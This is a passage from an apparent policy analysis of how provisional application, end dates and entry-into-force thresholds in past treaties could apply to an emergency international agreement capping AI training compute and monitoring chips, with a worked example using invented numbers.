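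Provisional application formally ended when the agreement entered into force in July 1996, but states that had not yet ratified could stay in the Authority as provisional members. To stay beyond November 1996, they needed permission from the Authority's council, which had to be satisfied that they were trying in good faith to ratify. No state could remain a provisional member after 16 November 1998.

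The deadline seems to have influenced some governments. Belgium and Poland ratified on 13 November 1998, three days before it. The United States and Canada missed it and lost their membership. Canada ratified in 2003, but the United States never has.

This was a good result for democratic consent, because the American government could not stay in the Authority indefinitely without the Senate's approval, and senators knew that doing nothing would end American membership. The result was mixed for effectiveness. The Authority kept its revised rules and most industrial members, but it lost the country with the largest economy. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law for mining in international waters, without the Authority's approval.

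A later deadline might not have helped, since the Senate has still not voted after three decades.

### Which remedies worked

| Remedy | Example | Effect on democratic consent | Effect on the treaty's operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | EU–UK trade agreement | The European Parliament voted before the date | No interruption |
| End date | Seabed agreement | No permanent membership without ratification | The Authority lost the United States and, for five years, Canada |
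| Partial application | EU–Canada trade agreement | The most disputed rules still await national ratification | Trade rules work, but the investment court does not |
| Advance vote | EU–Canada trade agreement | The European Parliament voted first, but most national parliaments did not | Seven months between the vote and the start |
| Duty to report | EU–Mercosur trade agreement | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

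An end date is the most reliable of these remedies, but how well it works depends largely on who can extend it. In the International Energy Agency, a majority of governments could extend the deadline as often as they liked, so it put little pressure on Turkey. The seabed agreement also allowed extensions, but only up to a final date. Without an end date, a promise can be forgotten, as may have happened with North Korea's 1986 declaration.

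Partial application works best if governments postpone the steps that are hardest to undo, as Switzerland did in the UBS case. It helps less when the urgent part of a treaty is also the most disputed.

An advance vote protects consent best, but it takes time. For emergencies, a parliament could instead authorise a type of agreement beforehand, with limits on its content and duration. The government could then act at once, but members would have voted without seeing the treaty itself.

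Reports are the weakest remedy if parliament can't act on them. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing and provisional application of the Interim Agreement* (2025) requires the Commission to report to the Parliament and the Council every six months on imports of sensitive farm products. These reports may help farmers, because the Commission can restrict imports that harm them. But they can't replace the Parliament's missing vote, and the decision sets no end date for provisional application.

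Drafters could also fix the problem that Cyprus exposed by requiring a government to notify its partners within, say, 30 days if its parliament rejects the treaty. Provisional application would then end for that country after a short notice period. Colombia's constitution already has a similar rule. The treaty clause would not delay the start of an emergency agreement, and it would give a later vote in parliament a definite legal effect.

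## How the shortcuts could serve an emergency AI agreement

Researchers have proposed several treaties to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development. The proposals mostly describe what governments would have to do and seldom say when the duties would begin. With the shortcuts used in 1974 and 1986, governments could start some duties on the day they signed, mainly warnings about accidents and limits on chip exports. Limits on training AI models would be much harder to start that quickly, because neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that allows them.

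### What the proposals say about taking effect

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban anyone from training a new AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

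Scher and colleagues want these measures ready for "rapid adoption" once leaders decide to act. But their closing articles cover only revision, withdrawal and duration, and don't set a threshold for entry into force or mention provisional application.

This omission affects the training limits. Under Article II, any further training of a model created before the agreement "entered into force" counts as post-training, which has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. A company could therefore build a huge model between signature and entry into force, then legally keep training it within that limit. If states applied the agreement provisionally, the drafters would need to move the cutoff to the start of provisional application.

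The draft does have a shortcut for later changes. Amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, and at first only the United States and China sit on the Council. Other countries in the agreement would have to accept amendments they never voted on, because they agreed to the Council's power when they joined.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a new agency and a council of fifteen. The agency's head could change the limits on AI training at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Amendments recommended by the council would pass unless a member objected within 90 days. Many parliaments would struggle to debate an amendment in that time.

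In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional" treaty. Public AI safety institutes would test models above a computing threshold, and governments would have to pause any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. They expect that people may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, when terms for entry and exit would matter most, but their list of provisions includes no such terms.

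*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, suggests that states first agree on a broad convention and then add detailed protocols. The paper, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, lists nine possible protocols. States can usually accept a general convention fairly quickly, but the demanding duties come later. For example, the UN's framework convention on climate change entered into force in 1994, and its Kyoto Protocol only in 2005. In an emergency, negotiators would have to adopt the urgent protocol together with the convention.

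Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) focuses on how an agreement should end. He recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, whereas Scher and colleagues would require twelve months.

### The one AI treaty that governments have negotiated

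The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The talks it launched in spring 2022 took about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The treaty requires governments to protect human rights and democracy when they or companies use AI, but it doesn't limit how powerful AI can become.

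The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Overheid.nl's Dutch Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. By 23 October 2026, more than two years later, only the EU had ratified the treaty, and it was not in force.

The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026, 617 days after signing it, even though it had already passed its AI Act and could use that law to carry out much of the treaty. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification at a ministerial meeting in Moldova.

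The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so it does not count toward the three. After the fifth qualifying ratification, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If four more signatories, including three members, had ratified on 5 December 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027. The treaty has no provisional application clause that would let signatories start sooner.

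The American Society of International Law (ASIL) has warned that the need for votes in the American and British legislatures limits the treaty's effectiveness. That overstates the British requirement, since the government can normally ratify without a vote if neither House objects.

Broader official talks have not yet become treaty negotiations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views but do not negotiate binding limits. The Assembly planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

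### What a 14-month delay would mean for AI

The IEP Agreement took 427 days to enter into force. Oil consumption and production change slowly enough that a plan drafted in 1974 still made sense in 1976, but AI changes much faster.

Finke cites a 2026 estimate that the best American models are around seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If progress continued at the same pace, a country seven months behind when the treaty was signed could reach the leader's starting point halfway through a 14-month delay and be seven months past it by the end. Finke also reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so one company could build three in succession before the treaty entered into force.

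A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken during the delay. Scher and colleagues cite research from 2024 which found that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over 427 days, it would fall by a factor of about 3.6. If a model needed 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train at signature, an equally capable model could be trained within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty entered into force. The limit would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP to have the effect the negotiators intended.

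Companies would also have an incentive to train their largest models before the limit took effect. According to Scher and colleagues, once a model exists that can automate much of AI research or cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control how people use it, which would take more intrusive inspections than a limit on training. A delay could therefore leave governments with a harder problem than limiting training.

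### Which duties could start at signature

The table shows whether governments already have the powers to promise and carry out six duties that often appear in AI proposals.

| Duty | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point and report incidents | Ready for what officials already know, under the president's power over foreign affairs; no general federal duty on developers to report | Ready; the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents | Ready for commercial models; Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents |
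| Share test results | Ready if the developer agrees; otherwise the Trade Secrets Act restricts disclosure | Partly ready; the 2023 rules on generative AI require some security assessments, but secrecy laws restrict sharing | Partly ready; Article 78 of the AI Act requires a confidentiality arrangement with the foreign regulator |
| Limit chip exports | Ready; Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Ready; Export Control Law of 2020 | Partly ready; Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 |
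| Cap training | Gap; needs an act of Congress | Probably possible by State Council regulation | Gap; needs new EU legislation |
| Admit foreign inspectors with immunities | Gap; needs an act of Congress for most private sites | Gap; probably needs the Standing Committee's approval | Gap; depends mainly on member states' laws |
| Fund a new agency | Only from money that Congress has already appropriated | Possible from the reserve fund under the Budget Law | Only from existing budget lines |

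Contact points between governments require the least legal authority. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 with a memorandum that took effect on signature. A government can also share the warnings it has without new legislation, but it may not know about an accident in a private laboratory. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but a state law is a weak basis for an international promise by the federal government.

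Sharing test results depends partly on developers' consent. American and British safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, with the companies' cooperation. If a developer refused, no general law would let American officials demand a test. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

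Controls on chip exports are the one major limit that both the United States and China could impose immediately. The US Commerce Department has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Article 9 of China's export control law lets the government place temporary controls of up to two years on goods not on its control list, including to meet international obligations.

In the EU, a treaty that applies only provisionally might not be enough for the European Commission to add goods to the common control list. The Commission can add them to match commitments made in export control groups or "by ratification" of treaties. Individual member states can act sooner on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did with chipmaking machines in 2023.

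Existing law falls furthest short on a training cap. American export law does not let the government stop a company from using its own chips at home. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and a president who ordered AI laboratories to stop training would face the same challenge. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't ban such training and generally exempts development work before a model reaches the market.

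China's State Council can issue binding regulations without a legislative vote, so it could probably cap AI training quickly unless the treaty conflicted with existing statutes.

Inspections would need new laws in almost every country. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took 18 months to pass the separate act needed to set out how inspectors could obtain warrants for private sites. The president can grant immunities to an international organisation's staff by executive order, but only if the United States belongs to the organisation under a treaty or an act of Congress.

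A treaty covering military data centres would need the EU's member states as parties, as well as the EU itself, because national security remains the member states' responsibility and the AI Act exempts military systems.

The IEP Agreement's hardest duties applied only in an oil emergency, but a treaty to stop a dangerous AI race would need its hardest duties to apply from the first day.

Governments could partly fill the gap by asking the few companies able to train the largest models to promise in writing to stay under the cap until legislatures acted. They should ask each company separately, since an agreement among the companies to keep to the cap might break antitrust law. To act together, the companies would need a legal defence like the one Congress gave oil companies in 1975.

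### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose six countries sign a treaty that caps training, admits inspectors and requires members to report accidents. All the figures in this example are invented. The countries' shares of the group's computing capacity are:

- A: 45 per cent
- B: 20 per cent
- C: 12 per cent
- D: 10 per cent
- E: 8 per cent
- F: 5 per cent

Every signatory applies the treaty provisionally from signature, except for provisions it lists when signing as conflicting with its law. The treaty enters into force a month after at least four countries with 70 per cent of the capacity have consented. Provisional application ends after 18 months. A country can leave on four months' notice, and must give that notice if its legislature rejects the treaty.

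A's law does not allow its government to cap training or admit inspectors, so A lists both. B lists only inspections. The table compares this treaty with one that needs just three consents and has no provisional application, assuming that the legislatures act on the same dates in both cases and that a country's consent takes effect after a month.

| Month | Event | Capacity under the cap: weighted treaty with provisional application | Capacity under the cap: three-state treaty without it |
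|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All six countries sign | 55% | 0% |
| 2 | E ratifies | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | D and F ratify | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | The three-state treaty enters into force | 55% | 23% |
| 5 | A's legislature passes a law allowing the cap and inspections | 100% | 23% |
| 7 | B's legislature rejects the treaty, and B gives notice | 100% | 23% |
| 9 | C ratifies | 100% | 23% |
| 10 | The three-state treaty takes effect for C | 100% | 35% |
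| 11 | B's notice expires | 80% | 35% |
| 14 | A ratifies | 80% | 35% |
| 15 | The weighted treaty enters into force, and the three-state treaty takes effect for A | 80% | 80% |
| 18 | The deadline for provisional application passes | 80% | 80% |

Over the 18 months, the cap covers an average of 80 per cent of capacity under the weighted treaty and 31 per cent under the three-state treaty. Inspections under the weighted treaty cover 35 per cent until month 5 and 80 per cent after that.

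This difference comes entirely from provisional application. If the three-state treaty also let the other signatories apply it provisionally, its cap would cover the same capacity throughout as the weighted treaty's. The choice of threshold matters when the largest country refuses.

Suppose A passes no enabling law and its legislature rejects the treaty in month 7, while B ratifies in month 14. The other five countries hold only 55 per cent of the capacity, so the weighted treaty can't enter into force. Their provisional application lapses in month 18, and no country is bound any longer. Under the three-state treaty, all five would still be bound, but A would be free to train any model it liked.

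The better result depends on the duty. Five countries can usefully warn one another about accidents without A, but they would be much less willing to hold back their own companies while A's raced ahead. It would therefore make sense to split the agreement, as governments did after Chernobyl, with a low threshold for warnings and a weighted one for the cap. Scher and colleagues also expect that states would divide their proposal among several agreements.

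The deadline also needs some flexibility. If A had ratified in month 18 instead of month 14, provisional application would have ended a month before the treaty entered into force. One extension with a fixed final date, as in the seabed agreement, would prevent such a gap without letting governments delay ratification indefinitely.

Computing capacity is also harder to measure than oil consumption. The IEP's founders could use published figures for 1973, but governments may not know how many AI chips a rival has. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Negotiators would probably have to write fixed shares into the treaty, because otherwise a dispute about secret data centres could cast doubt on whether the treaty was in force.

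### Steps that cannot be undone

Critics of provisional application can fairly object that a legislature's later refusal to ratify has little effect if the government has already destroyed chips or revealed military secrets. Drafters can meet much of this objection by starting with reversible steps.

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring groups of chips equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, mostly where they already are. The authorities would find smaller groups by day 10, still smaller ones by day 100, and the smallest over a period of two years. A provisional version could cover counting, sealing and monitoring chips, but not moving or destroying them. Governments could also run safety tests immediately and withhold the confidential results until the legislature voted, much as Switzerland withheld bank clients' data in the UBS case.

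Some losses would remain. Inspectors can't forget what they have seen in a data centre. A company that stops training for a year may lose customers for good, and a country may lose its lead to one outside the treaty. Governments could compensate companies, but they would need money from the same legislature.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a laboratory trains a dangerous model during the delay and someone copies it, no later vote can remove every copy. A temporary cap is easier to undo than the spread of a model, which is a good argument for including the cap in the provisional stage where the law allows.

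### Whether easy exit would start a race

The Vienna Convention requires no notice period by default, so a government that feared a rival was about to leave an AI treaty might leave first. The proposed notice periods are meant to prevent different dangers.

| Rule | Notice | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention default | None | Keep provisional application flexible |
| IEP Agreement | 60 days | Warn the other members |
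| Finke | 4 months | Let members respond before an outsider catches up |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Remove the departing state's ability to build dangerous AI |

Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. Since the fastest construction took about four months, a member that gave four months' notice of withdrawal when building began could resume training in time to stay ahead. His proposed notice period is short by ordinary standards, as about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have periods at least as long. He also argues that a state with no acceptable way to withdraw would be more likely to break the agreement.

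Notice alone would do little to stop a member that wanted to race. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and even 100 of them could do it in 117 days, just within Finke's four-month notice period. The cap and the monitoring must therefore continue until the notice expires.

Scher and colleagues go further and would require a departing state to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment during the twelve-month notice period. That would protect the other members better, but few governments could promise it before their legislatures voted. An American president, for instance, would need Congress to authorise taking private companies' chips and to pay for them. A strict exit rule would therefore probably have to wait for ratification, with a shorter notice period applying until then.

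A sunset date can also start a race. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare for larger training runs. He also expects interested parties to focus their lobbying on the renewal decision. In the worked example, A's companies could order chips in month 14 if they expected their legislature to refuse. Drafters could reduce this danger by keeping chip export limits and reports of large purchases in place for several months after the cap lapses.

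### When the most important state is excused

The worked example also shows why critics distrust limitation clauses. For the first five months, the treaty capped training in every country except the one with the most computing power. The United States could easily be that country, since its government has no law for capping training. Its partners might conclude that they had slowed their own companies to America's advantage.

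They could protect themselves with a condition like the one the Netherlands attached to the Chernobyl conventions, under which the cap would start only when countries with 80 per cent of the capacity could apply it. In the example, this would delay the cap until month 5 and reduce its average coverage from 80 to 64 per cent. But no country would be bound by the cap while A was not, and A's government would have a strong argument for asking its legislature to act quickly.

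The condition should not apply to accident warnings or export limits, which could still begin at signature. The treaty could also set a deadline for removing items from each country's list. It should state that a power missing from national law counts as a legal obstacle only if the government lists it, because courts have disagreed about whether such gaps count.

A better solution is to pass the laws before the crisis. Congress could give the president power to cap AI training if the United States joined an agreement with specified countries. The power would expire unless Congress renewed it. The EU could do the same.

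### Executive agreements and non-binding arrangements

Some researchers think AI treaties are unrealistic in the near future. Scholefield and colleagues' review of proposals describes work that favours voluntary standards and declarations because of geopolitical competition and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying treaties. If governments do not intend to create legal duties, they can usually start at once, without ratification, provisional application or an entry-into-force threshold.

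Scher and colleagues include such arrangements in one possible path towards their agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information each year and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits later. The two countries already took a small step in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither president needed a vote to make this commitment.

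Non-binding arrangements can work well when countries enforce them through their own laws. More than 40 countries coordinate their controls on military and dual-use exports this way under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which is not a treaty. Limits on AI chips could work the same way, but Wassenaar decides by consensus, so an emergency group would probably need to be smaller.

For accident warnings, the United States could instead make a binding executive agreement that took effect on signature. China's State Council could probably approve such an agreement if it required no change to Chinese law. Unlike a declaration, the agreement would legally oblige the two governments to warn each other from the first day.

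Neither method would give officials the power to cap training where the law does not already allow it. A president could use a declaration to promise an immediate pause and persuade American companies to cooperate, but a company that later resumed training would break no law. China would know this when it decided how long to hold back its own laboratories. An informal pause might still be useful during the few weeks when legislatures considered emergency laws, especially if each government let the other monitor its largest data centres.
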